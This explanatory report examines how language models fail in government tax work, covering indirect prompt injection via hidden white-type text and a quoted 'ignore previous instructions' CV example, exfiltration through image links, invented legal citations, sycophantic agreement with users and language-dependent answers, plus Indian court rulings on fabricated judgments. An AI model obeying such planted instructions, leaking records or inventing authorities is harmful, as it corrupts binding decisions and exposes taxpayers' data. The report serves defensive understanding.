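# How Language Models Fail in Government Work: Prompt Injection, Invented Legal Citations, and Translated or Adversarial Inputs

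## How governments use language models and where they can fail

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes its answer by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are services built on language models. Officials use them to summarise files, look up rules, translate letters and draft decisions, and governments also offer them to the public as chatbots. The models are fluent and often right, but they fail in three ways that matter in government work: they follow instructions hidden in documents, they cite law that does not exist, and they answer differently when someone translates a question, rewords it or writes it to mislead.

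The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI in its federal agencies. The edition that the White House budget office released on 14 April 2026 lists 3,611 uses in 56 agencies. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had piloted or deployed 1,818 of them, and that the total rose 105 percent in a year, from 1,757. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the rise at nearly 70 percent, which implies a larger starting count. The total is a loose guide to the use of language models because it covers every kind of AI. NASA alone went from 18 entries to 425, mainly by listing research projects that it had left out before. Eric Ueland, the budget office's deputy director for management, gave a closer measure of language model use when he said that in 2025 more than three quarters of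 the large agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 employees or more.

The count of AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, rose from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Thirteen of the 126 were voice bots or chatbots for taxpayers, which handled nearly 25 million sessions in the 2025 filing season, up from about 5 million the year before. Most of the other uses were still in development. GAO also found that the IRS's own list omitted some AI tools for building criminal cases.

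European officials use much the same products. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026), a report for the watchdog AlgorithmWatch, found general chatbots alongside in-house tools such as the Swiss GovGPT in its study of Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Britain's in-house tool, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025. By October the government was winding it down, partly because Microsoft's Copilot had become free to many departments. Tools can be replaced so quickly that even a careful test may describe one that officials no longer use.

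### What goes into an answer

Apart from its training, a language model has only its context to work with, which is all the text it reads before it answers. In a tax office, the context might begin with a system prompt, the service operator's standing instructions to the model (such as "you assist tax officers, answer briefly, name the provision you rely on"), followed by the officer's message and perhaps forty pages of a taxpayer's correspondence. The model receives these texts as one sequence, though a person would see at once that they differ in authority. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, traces many of the security weaknesses of language models to this shared channel for data and instructions.

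Training gives a model broad knowledge of subjects that many people have written about, but it is less reliable on specifics. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, a lay guide for US agencies, warns that a model may do poorly on questions about particular facts unless someone supplies the relevant material. This is usually done through retrieval, in which a search program fetches passages from a chosen collection, such as the tax code and the office's manual, and adds them to the model's context. The office can update the collection without retraining the model. The model can base its answer on the passages, but it may still stray from them. Models also choose words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different days.

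Some systems are agents, which are language models that can use tools to search records or send messages, for example. The model writes a command, ordinary software carries it out and adds the result to the context, and the model writes the next command. An agent's bad output can be an action as well as a wrong sentence. Many operators therefore add guardrails, which are separate checks that block or change a model's inputs or outputs. A guardrail might stop any draft that contains another person's tax number.

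### Names for the failures

Prompt injection is text placed in a model's input so that the model follows it instead of its operator's instructions. It is indirect when the text is in a document or web page. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate has added hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. The candidate only has to submit the CV and needs no access to the recruiter's system.

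A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its operator has forbidden. People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injections, and the two do overlap, because a user can type an injection directly into the chat window. But a jailbreak is the user's own deliberate attack, whereas the user in an indirect injection is usually an official who has opened a file in good faith, unaware that it contains an attacker's instructions. Training that official to use the chatbot responsibly does not remove those instructions from the file.

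A hallucinated citation is a reference to a case, statute or study that does not exist, or to a real one whose content is misrepresented. It can occur without an attacker. The second kind is harder to catch, because someone who only searches for the name will find a real source and may stop there.

An adversarial input is any input made to cause a failure. Examples include prompt injections, jailbreaks, and questions with deliberately false premises, such as a request for details of a tax relief that never existed. A letter in Portuguese or a clumsily worded question is not adversarial, because the writer does not intend to cause a failure, but it may change a model's answer as much as an attack would.

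### One taxpayer's file

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a tax office writes to a self-employed caterer that it intends to disallow the cost of her van because she also seems to drive it privately. She replies in Portuguese and attaches a mileage log and some garage invoices.

She uploads the papers. Software turns the scans into text, and a model translates the letter. GAO lists four IRS projects that extract data from paper tax forms and describes two IRS translation tools. Hidden instructions can enter when the software extracts the text. No officer would see a line of white type on a white page, but the software would turn it into ordinary text. That line might be an instruction to treat every expense as verified. The caterer may not have written it; it could have come from her adviser or from a template she downloaded. The model may also mistranslate the letter. If it renders a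 formal objection as a request for more time, the office may start the wrong procedure, and a colleague who reads only the English version will not notice. Tax vocabulary matters a lot in these translations. IRS staff told GAO that one of the translation tools had let them improve its glossary of tax terms, and that the agency had cancelled the contract for that tool without consulting the officials responsible for it.

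Next, the model summarises the file in one page, and an injected line causes it to describe the mileage log as verified. The officer's wording can also affect the summary. A request to summarise the evidence of private use is likely to produce a different account from a request to summarise how the van is used. Marsh reports small-scale tests in which changing the audience described to a model could reverse its assessment of the evidence, even though the prompt repeatedly asked for an evidence-based answer. The tests do not establish how often this happens.

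Summaries also leave things out by design. *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in the Singapore government journal ETHOS, describes a caseworker who relies on a summary that omits a person's care for a chronically ill relative, and so misjudges how much time and money that person has. A reader can easily disregard irrelevant material in a summary but can't tell from the summary what it omits. In the caterer's case, omissions make the other failures harder to find, because an officer who works from the summary never goes back to the scan with the white type or the sentence that the model mistranslated.

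The officer then does legal research, asking the model which rulings govern mixed-use vehicles. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* describes an internal IRS chatbot with a similar purpose, which answers employees' questions about the agency's manual of policies and procedures. The model can hallucinate citations at this step, and an officer can unintentionally prompt it to do so by asking a question that assumes a ruling exists, such as which ruling bars all deductions for mixed-use vehicles.

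The model then drafts the decision from the summary and the research. Drafting is a newer use than fraud detection, and Stenbøg's (2026) presentation for the OECD, *The Use of AI in Tax Administrations*, lists drafts and summaries among the emerging directions in tax offices. An invented ruling in a list of search results looks like a lead to follow up, but once it is in a finished decision, it looks like something a colleague has already checked. If the system is an agent, it may also retrieve the caterer's earlier returns or email the garage about an invoice, and a hidden instruction could then cause it to send her data to a stranger.

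Last, an officer reads the draft and signs. Ascher worries that this review will become a formality, because staff have too little time or because confident prose makes them less careful. The guide recommends that agencies not use a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule fits one named case far more easily than whether it fits all relevant precedent. The officer's review therefore protects the caterer from some errors better than others. The officer can look up a cited ruling in a few minutes, but finding the white type or the mistranslation means going back to the original papers, in Portuguese, with some reason to be suspicious. Officials do not always make even the easy check, as Indian courts have found in tax cases that relied on invented rulings.

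### What is particular to administration

A tax decision is legally binding, so the taxpayer owes the money even on a badly reasoned decision until she gets it overturned, and she may have only weeks to object. The state must also give reasons, and an invented ruling undermines the reasons she needs to contest the decision. Ascher describes a related duty in American rulemaking, where agencies must respond to significant public comments and a court can strike down a rule if they don't. A model can write what look like reasons or responses when nobody has considered the case or the comments.

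Legal protection can depend on how an office describes the model's role in a decision. US agencies must apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. FedScoop puts this at 12 percent of the 2025 inventory. An office could say that the officer's judgement was the basis for the caterer's decision and that the model only helped. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, would ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all, which is easier to determine. Friedler's test is better, because the model in the caterer's case shaped what the officer read, which law the officer saw and the argument in the letter, yet it still might not count as a principal basis.

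Taxpayers must give a tax office their data, whereas a customer who distrusts a shop's chatbot can go elsewhere. In *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated*, the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) told the IRS to keep restricting staff access to outside generative AI sites so that the agency does not inadvertently reveal sensitive information.

The office also cannot choose who writes to it, and it has to process many documents from people with money at stake. GAO (2026), in a separate report on the agency's workforce, found that the IRS's backlog of taxpayer correspondence was still above pre-pandemic levels at the end of fiscal year 2025. That is a strong reason to automate the reading, but doing so conflicts with a rule of thumb David C recommends, that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. If the office applied this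 rule strictly, a model reading the caterer's letter could see only what the caterer could see, and much tax work depends on comparing a taxpayer's account with confidential records from elsewhere.

Finally, governments owe people the same answer on the same facts, whatever language they write in and however well they know official vocabulary. This obligation also applies to public chatbots such as GOV.UK Chat and America.gov, where the model answers citizens directly, without an officer in between.

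### Kinds of evidence

Offices often lack their own figures on how frequently these failures happen. Glover (2026), in *IRS Should Analyze Chatbot Applications, TIGTA Says*, reported that the same inspector general was still advising the IRS in June 2026 to develop a way to measure the accuracy of its debt-collection chat tools. The evidence therefore comes from several kinds of sources, each useful for a different question.

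Theory can explain why a failure occurs and whether it can be fully cured, but not how often it happens in any office. Court rulings establish that a particular person signed a document containing an invented citation, and what the legal consequences were. They cannot show how often this happens, because only disputed decisions reach a judge. Incident reports can show that an attack worked on a system in real use, but they depend on somebody noticing the attack and being willing to publish.

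Controlled experiments can measure how often a system fails. For injections and jailbreaks, researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim. This rate is specific to the attacks, tools and defences they chose. Tests of live services show what a citizen would have received on a given day, but outsiders can rarely see the system prompt or the retrieved passages behind an answer. The results of these tests also depend on how they score abstention, which is when a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. A chatbot that abstains from half of all tax questions may make few errors but be of little use.

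Experiments with staff test how well officials judge a system's output before signing off on it. They measure overreliance, which is accepting the output when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting it when it is right. Most published scores for language models come instead from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule and are good for comparing models. For summaries, ETHOS cautions that a poor result before launch is a reason for concern, but a good one does not establish that the system will work on the next official's documents.

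## Why models obey hidden instructions, invent citations and change answers with wording or language

Before a language model processes the caterer's file, software splits the whole context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The same token always gets the same numbers, so "approve" in the tax office's system prompt and "approve" in white type on a garage invoice are identical when they enter the model. The model also receives each token's position in the sequence, which is a clue to where the token came from, but nothing ensures that the model uses it.

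To choose each token of its answer, a model combines information from all the tokens before it, using a mechanism called attention. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces prompt injection to this step. Attention works the same way on an operator's instruction, a retrieved document and an attacker's text, so any of them can influence the output. The same design makes models useful, because they can take directions from anywhere in their context. For example, an officer can write "use the layout of the attached letter" and get a sensible result.

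### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls naming prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Suppose a tax office's website asks for a taxpayer number and pastes whatever the visitor types into a database command that retrieves the matching record. A visitor who types a number followed by an extra condition in SQL, the database language, can make the command return every record. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which sends the command with a gap for the number and supplies the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text as a value to look up, even if it contains SQL.

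Willison emphasises that the two attacks have the same cause, but David C, writing for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, argues that this fix has no counterpart in a language model, which only predicts the next token and has no separate category for data. The difference matters because security staff who know SQL injection may assume that prompt injection can be fixed too. SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards safer defaults. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never decline in the same way.

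In the blog post, David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit the damage a confused model can do. Ordinary software with fixed rules should decide which actions are possible. An office that can't accept the remaining risk should not use a model for the task.

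Two simpler defences help less than they seem to. A filter can block the phrase "ignore previous instructions", but an attacker can rephrase it in endless ways. Developers can also put markers around the caterer's letter and tell the model that everything between them is data. David C reports that Microsoft found this makes attacks harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) also recommends it as good practice, but adds that markers and warnings do not create a hard boundary. They are text in the same input as the letter, and an attacker may be able to imitate them. The LLMON project trains models to carry out only those instructions that an explicit call identifies by name. This could work much better than a warning, but only if the model has learned the rule well enough.

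None of this proves that better training could never solve the problem, but Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) try to prove it in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They require that decisions that carry authority, such as refusing a request or using a tool, depend only on what an untrusted text means. If two versions of a letter mean the same thing, the model should make the same decisions about both.

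The proof starts with the limit on how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text using only the numbers inside the model. If both kinds of text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV). TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when both kinds of text produce the same distribution of numbers and 1 when the distributions never overlap. With a TV of 0.98, even the best possible judge would misidentify one piece of text in a hundred. Untrusted text also affects the model's decisions, because attention mixes it with everything else. Training cannot guarantee the right behaviour on every phrasing, because it can cover only a finite number and there are unlimited ways to encode a message.

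This result is narrower than it sounds. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that trusted and untrusted text overlap in the model's deeper layers. The property they rule out is also a kind of consistency. A model that obeyed every instruction in every letter, however phrased, would have this property and still be useless to a tax office. Without it, the office can't be sure that a defence that works on the phrasings in a test will work on the next one. The theorem also gives no failure rate, and it would hold for a model that failed once in a billion letters.

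Pant and colleagues' theory also excludes systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which an outside program authorises the model's actions. The second design is close to David C's advice about fixed rules. The theory therefore supports a strong conclusion about models on their own, but a much weaker one about the systems that offices build around them.

### When a hidden instruction can leak data

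An attacker who gets an instruction into the caterer's file can steal confidential records only if the system that reads the file can also access those records and send them out. Willison describes this dangerous combination as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally.

A tax office can hardly avoid the first two, since it holds confidential records and has to read what people send it. That leaves the third, a way to send data out, which is easy to overlook. Besides using an email tool, a model may be able to load an image from a web address, and an attacker can tell it to put a tax number into that address. The attacker's server then records the number when it receives the request. A link that an officer clicks can send data out in the same way. Willison lists attacks of this type on products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and others,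 and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route that the data took out.

An office can also create the combination by accident, for example by buying a document reader this year, connecting it to a records search next year and later adding an email tool. Each purchase may look safe on its own, and no single vendor is responsible for the result. Willison is sceptical of guardrail products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks. An attacker can send a hundred letters and needs only one to get through, and a 95 percent catch rate would be unacceptable in web security.

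The three-part condition applies to data theft, but an injection can also do other harm. The instruction to describe the caterer's mileage log as verified can work without access to other people's records or an internet connection, as long as an officer relies on the summary. Cutting the model off from email and the web therefore removes most of the leak risk but does not prevent corrupted decisions. Some leak risk remains because the office has to write back. If the model can search other taxpayers' files while drafting a reply to the caterer, it could put data from those files in the letter, and only the officer's review would stop it. Experiments with agents have measured how often attacks succeed under particular defences.

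### Why a model produces citations that do not exist

Models can invent citations without being attacked. The best-known theory of why comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech. According to this theory, the first stage of training produces false statements, and the way developers score models afterwards discourages answers such as "I don't know".

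In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Later stages, together called post-training, turn this base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will make errors even if the text it learns from contains none. They do this by comparing writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and invalid ones.

Imagine a pile of statements, half of them valid and half of them wrong ones picked at random. Any language model can sort the pile: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability greater than 1 divided by the number of possible wrong statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

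error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − (number of valid statements ÷ number of wrong ones) − δ

where δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the true frequencies at that cut-off.

If a person's birthday appears nowhere in the training text, the model can do no better than give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. The cut-off is slightly higher, at 1/364, because there are 364 wrong dates. The model rejects every date, including the right one, and so gets half the pile wrong. Here δ is zero, and the formula gives 2 × ½ − 1/364, or about 99.7 percent, which matches how often a random date would be wrong.

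A model could avoid the bound by having a large δ, for example by always answering "I don't know". Pretraining discourages a large δ because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in the text, so the argument applies to base models. Kalai and colleagues say that hallucination is not inevitable for every system, since a program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate.

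The theory also predicts which facts models will tend to get wrong. A model can learn spelling and grammar from many examples because they follow patterns, but a birthday follows no pattern, so the model must have seen that particular one. To estimate how many such facts are missing from the training text, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items appearing exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The full theorem subtracts some correction terms, which lower the 20 percent to about 18 with 100 million training examples and δ at zero.

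Rarity in the training data may explain some of the errors in law, since a tribunal's ruling may appear only once while thousands of documents cite a leading supreme court judgment. But rarity can't be the whole explanation for invented references. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of the paper, that books and articles usually get several mentions, on authors' web pages and in reference lists, yet models have often invented references to them. They suggest that a neural network stores references less well than a database. This is consistent with what invented rulings look like. The form of a citation is a pattern that a model can learn very well, but which name goes with which year and number is an arbitrary fact, so a model can get the form right and the ruling wrong. It is still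 unclear how much of the problem in law comes from rare rulings and how much from poor storage.

*Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper about earlier work by Kalai and Vempala, notes that in their framework a fact is anything the source documents can contain. A repealed tax rule repeated on thousands of old web pages would count as a fact. A model that learned it perfectly would not be hallucinating in this sense, but it would still mislead the officer.

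### Scoring that rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to say when it doesn't know, and the second half of the theory explains why this has happened less than one might expect. Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is. A model with a 10 percent chance of naming the right ruling averages 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining.

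Now suppose that a wrong answer loses 3 points and abstaining still scores 0. A model that is right with probability p scores p − 3(1 − p) on average if it guesses, which is above zero only if p is above 75 percent. The 10 percent guess now loses 2.6 points on average. With a penalty of L, guessing beats abstaining only when p is greater than L ÷ (1 + L). (The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold in one place, but its own formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) The table gives the average score for a guess.

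| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −4.00 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | −1.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.00 |

Scoring that doesn't penalize wrong answers is plainly unsuitable for official decisions. If the model gives no ruling, the officer loses a few minutes, but signing a decision that cites an invented one may lose the case. Yet nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for answering "I don't know". On a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors by abstaining. For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues also told four leading models of late 2025 how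 errors would be scored. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four did worse than a model that always abstained would have.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether these incentives cause invented citations, using open models at successive stages of training. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, science and medicine. Some concerned well-known sources, some concerned obscure but real ones, and some had no correct source. Fabrication rose from 4.8 percent before post-training to 56.7 percent after it. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models. One would expect this if training had rewarded answers that look well supported.

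But Naboulsi had also predicted that the increase would be largest on the questions where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, and it wasn't. A simpler explanation is that post-trained models do what users ask, and these users asked for citations. The paper's conclusion on the incentive theory is "possibly, but not proven", because only an experiment that changed the rewards during training could settle it. Whatever the cause, an officer who adds "cite your authorities" to a question as a precaution may make an invented ruling more likely.

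Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmark questions state the penalty for a wrong answer so that models can adjust to it. An office might try something similar with a system prompt such as "name a ruling only if you are at least 90 percent sure". Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models barely responded to the number. Limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20 to 91 percent. Raising the threshold from 50 to 90 percent under that instruction should have increased abstention further, but lowered it by less than one percentage point. The four leading models in the *Nature* paper did abstain more as the threshold rose, so larger models may do better. Still, if a chatbot abstains more often after such an instruction, the office shouldn't assume that it is abstaining on the right questions.

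### What retrieval does and does not fix

Retrieval helps a lot to prevent citations to nonexistent cases because it gives the model real rulings to work from. But Kalai and colleagues note that their argument about scoring also applies to systems with retrieval. When the search finds nothing useful, a model that developers selected for accuracy still scores better by guessing than by declining to answer. For this reason, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) scores retrieval products with a penalty of 4 for each wrong answer, which makes guessing worthwhile only when the model is at least 80 percent confident.

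Some questions have no right answer to retrieve. For example, if no ruling bars all deductions for mixed-use vehicles, a search for one will still return the nearest matches, and the model may present one of them as the ruling the officer asked for. OpenAI's research summary *Why language models hallucinate* explains that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions are unanswerable, but that a model can avoid hallucinating on them by abstaining.

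Even when the answer is in the collection, the search may return the wrong passage. Search programs rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, which is a poor test of legal relevance. A search about a sole trader's van may return a ruling on company cars because it uses the same words about private mileage, and miss the ruling that matters because it uses the term "dual purpose" and never mentions a van. Naboulsi likewise points out that a legal research tool with access to a database of cases won't necessarily find the right one.

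An overruled case is harder to deal with. When a higher court overrules a judgment, the text of the old judgment doesn't change. It still says that the taxpayer may deduct the full cost, in language that matches the officer's question. A different document shows that the judgment is no longer good law, as does a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a case. Unless the office connects that information to the search, the model has no sign that the case was overruled. The same problem arises when the office updates a manual without removing the old edition.

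Finally, the model may have the right passage but misread the holding, the part of a judgment that decides the case. Judges often set out the losing side's argument at length and in its strongest form before rejecting it. Retrieval systems usually cut long documents into short passages, and a passage that ends before the rejection looks like a statement of the law. Even with the full text, a model can state the opposite of what the court decided. Kalai and colleagues class answers that contradict the text given to the model as a separate type of hallucination, and they say search may not help with it.

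In all of these errors the cited case is real, so looking up its name won't reveal the problem. With retrieval, reviewers have fewer invented cases to catch, but a larger share of the remaining errors can be found only by reading the judgment. Researchers have measured both kinds of error in commercial legal tools that use retrieval.

### Why wording changes the answer

A model may respond differently to two letters with the same meaning, although people expect the same response. In a step of their proof, Pant and colleagues show that two texts with the same meaning enter the model as different sequences of numbers, whether they are two English phrasings or a sentence and its translation. Training usually brings the answers close together if the model has learned from enough examples of both, but it does not guarantee that they will be the same.

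Wording also carries hints about what the writer wants. In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Ascher writes that because models are trained to be helpful, they tend to agree with the views a user seems to hold, and over a long conversation they may come to treat the user's assumptions as facts. If the officer calls the van "her private car" in the first message, the model may still treat it as one ten messages later, when it drafts the decision.

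Ascher suggests asking the same question several times with slightly different wording. Disagreement between the answers is a useful warning, but the answers can also agree and be wrong, because they all come from the same model, which can repeat an error it learned in training.

### Why language changes the answer

The most basic cause is how much text the model learned from in each language. *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026) cites earlier research in which performance in a language correlated with that language's share of the training text. The argument about rare facts also supports this explanation, since English web pages may explain a tax relief thousands of times and Portuguese pages once or never. Models can transfer some knowledge between languages, but they may not do so for a particular rule.

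Legal questions add another problem, because people who share a language may live under different countries' laws. Most Portuguese text about deducting the cost of a van presumably concerns the tax law of Portugal or Brazil. If the caterer asks a public chatbot in Portuguese about the rules where she now lives, it may give her the rules of a country she has left. The answer would be fluent and might even cite a real statute.

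Tokens are a second source of differences. The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, builds its vocabulary from a sample of text that is usually mostly English. Common English words therefore become single tokens, while words in other languages break into several. *Inherited Weights* (2026) measured this on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two Brazilian Portuguese versions needed 1.15 and 1.22 times as many tokens as the English text. The effect is small for the caterer, because forty pages in Portuguese take up about as much room as 46 to 49 pages in English.

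The same text can take many more tokens in other languages than in English. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found that GPT-4o needed 1.56 times as many tokens for Bengali as for English, and 2.37 times as many for Yoruba, which uses the Latin alphabet. At the Bengali rate, a 128,000-token context holds only what 82,000 tokens would hold in English, so a long file is more likely to need cutting or summarising before the model can process it. The difference comes from the encoding rather than the languages themselves. *Removable and Irreducible* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) found that one widely used tokenizer needed up to 8.9 times as many tokens for Indian scripts, although the information in the texts differed by less than 6 percent. An office can partly control this through its choice of product, since *M-GATE* (2026) reports that the choice of tokenizer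 alone can change the number of tokens in a given language by a factor of four to six.

More tokens raise costs and leave less room in the context window, but it is less clear that they make answers worse. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models in 16 African languages and found lower accuracy where words broke into more pieces, but the link was statistically significant in only about half of the comparisons. Languages that need more tokens also tend to have little training text, so the two causes are hard to separate.

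Some legal terms have no equivalent in the other language, which would be a problem even for a perfect model. In Portuguese tax procedure, a *reclamação graciosa* (literally a "gracious complaint") is a formal challenge to an assessment that a taxpayer brings before the tax authority, not a court. If the caterer uses the phrase in her letter and the model translates it as "complaint", her objection may go to the team that handles rude staff and long waiting times, while the deadline for objecting passes. "Appeal" is closer but may suggest a court. A good human translator would keep the Portuguese term and add a note. A model can do the same if asked, but by default it tends to produce the smoothest English sentence, which hides the lack of an exact equivalent.

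The last cause is that developers have done most of their safety training in English. This training teaches a model what to refuse, and it needs large sets of examples and human judgements. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and concluded that safety behaviour learned in English does not transfer reliably to low-resource languages, which are those with little digital text. *LSR* (2026) cites an estimate that one common method of safety training cuts harmful output by about 45 percent in high-resource languages but only 20 percent in low-resource ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that requests in low-resource languages were only weakly connected to the patterns inside models that accompany refusal in English. This correlation doesn't establish that the weak connection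 causes the failures.

Most of this research is about dangerous requests, such as how to make weapons, which a tax office seldom receives. But Shen and colleagues (2024) found that models also follow ordinary instructions less reliably in low-resource languages. A system prompt that forbids a chatbot to discuss other taxpayers may therefore work less reliably in Hausa than in English. Portuguese has plenty of training text, so the caterer is probably better protected than a neighbour who writes in Yoruba.

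Guardrails can have the same weakness if their developers trained them mainly on English. One remedy is to translate a message into English before checking it. According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Bell and colleagues (2025) found that this detected abusive text better in most low-resource languages than a checker that handles many languages directly. However, the translation can lose details that the checker needs. A government could also train a model further on the national language, but Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), also in the review, found that this can weaken the model's safety training even when the new text is harmless. A ministry that does this would need to repeat its safety tests in every language that its public uses.

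## Court rulings on official decisions that cited invented law

When an official relies on a judgment that does not exist, the person affected usually has to discover the error and raise it in court. Courts in India, Australia, England and the United States have dealt with such cases. Their rulings are good evidence of what happens after an official signs a document containing an invented citation, because a judge has read the document and heard the office's explanation. They are weaker evidence of how the citation got there, since few officials have admitted using AI.

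### KMG Wires and the three missing judgments

KMG Wires, an Indian company, declared an income of ₹3.09 crore (30.9 million rupees) for the 2023-24 assessment year. On 27 March 2025 the tax department's National Faceless Assessment Centre, which handles cases electronically so that taxpayers and officers do not meet, assessed the company's income at ₹27.91 crore (279.1 million rupees, or about US$3 million). KMG asked the Bombay High Court to set the assessment aside. TaxHeal's *HC Quashes Assessment Order for Ignoring Supplier’s Reply and Denying Hearing* (2025) reproduces the court's order of 6 October 2025.

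Two additions explain the whole difference between the figures. The smaller, about ₹2.16 crore, was for purchases from a metal supplier. The officer rejected these purchases mainly on the ground that the supplier had not answered a notice the department sent on 4 March, which asked for a reply by the next day. The supplier had replied on 8 March, 19 days before the officer issued the assessment, with about 100 pages of invoices, transport receipts and tax returns. The department's lawyer told the court that inspectors had found no such business operating at the supplier's address, which might be a fair reason to doubt the purchases. But the department admitted that the officer seemed not to have considered the reply, and it apologised.

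The larger addition, ₹22.66 crore, concerned loans from the company's directors. Indian law lets the department tax money in a company's books as income if the company can't explain it satisfactorily. The officer added the peak balance of the loans, the most that KMG owed the directors at any time in the year. This included the opening balance, which KMG already owed when the year began. To justify including it, the officer cited three judgments that don't exist. KMG's lawyer said that several real rulings, including some by the Bombay High Court itself, hold that the opening balance can't be added. The officer had also never shown KMG the calculation or warned it of the addition.

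The department called the citations an error and said that an officer had corrected it on 22 September 2025, two weeks before the ruling. It still maintained that the addition was right. It did not explain where the judgments had come from, and the court said it was the department's job to do so. The judges remarked that people tend to rely heavily on AI results, and that officials with quasi-judicial functions (those who decide individual cases much as a judge would) must cross-check such results before using them. itatonline's *KMG Wires Pvt. Ltd. v. NFAC* (2025), a digest for tax lawyers, presents this warning as one of the main points of the case. The court inferred from the missing judgments that AI had been used, but made no finding that anyone had used it.

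The court cancelled the assessment, the demand for payment and a penalty notice, and sent the case back to the assessing officer. It ordered the officer to set out the proposed additions in a new notice, hold a personal hearing and issue a reasoned decision by 31 December 2025. The officer also had to give KMG at least seven days' notice of any judgments the new decision would rely on. This safeguard is useful because it lets the taxpayer look up the judgments before the decision becomes binding.

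The court did not decide whether KMG owed the tax, and it awarded no costs. KMG spent six months and paid its own lawyers to return to its original position. It had also filed an ordinary appeal in case the deadline passed. The ruling does not establish that invented judgments alone are enough to overturn an assessment. The court relied on natural justice, which includes the right to a fair hearing. The ignored reply and the missing warning would have breached that right even if all three judgments had been real.

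### The officer who admitted using AI

In Gujarat, a tax officer did admit it. Faiz Enterprise, a sole proprietorship, had lost its registration for goods and services tax (GST), which a business needs to charge the tax lawfully. According to *Gujarat HC Quashes GST Orders Over AI-Cited Non-Existent Judgments* (Kanoi, 2026), the tax office cancelled the registration on 15 December 2025 and refused to restore it in March 2026. An appeal authority issued its own order in May, apparently without noticing anything wrong with the citations.

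The decision cited three cases. *State of Gujarat v. Aarbee Structures* does not exist. *Sri Vinayaga Agencies*, from the Madras High Court, and *Jyoti Tar Products*, from the Calcutta High Court, are real, but their citations were wrong and neither applied to the dispute. A reviewer who searched only for the case names would have found these two and could have missed the errors.

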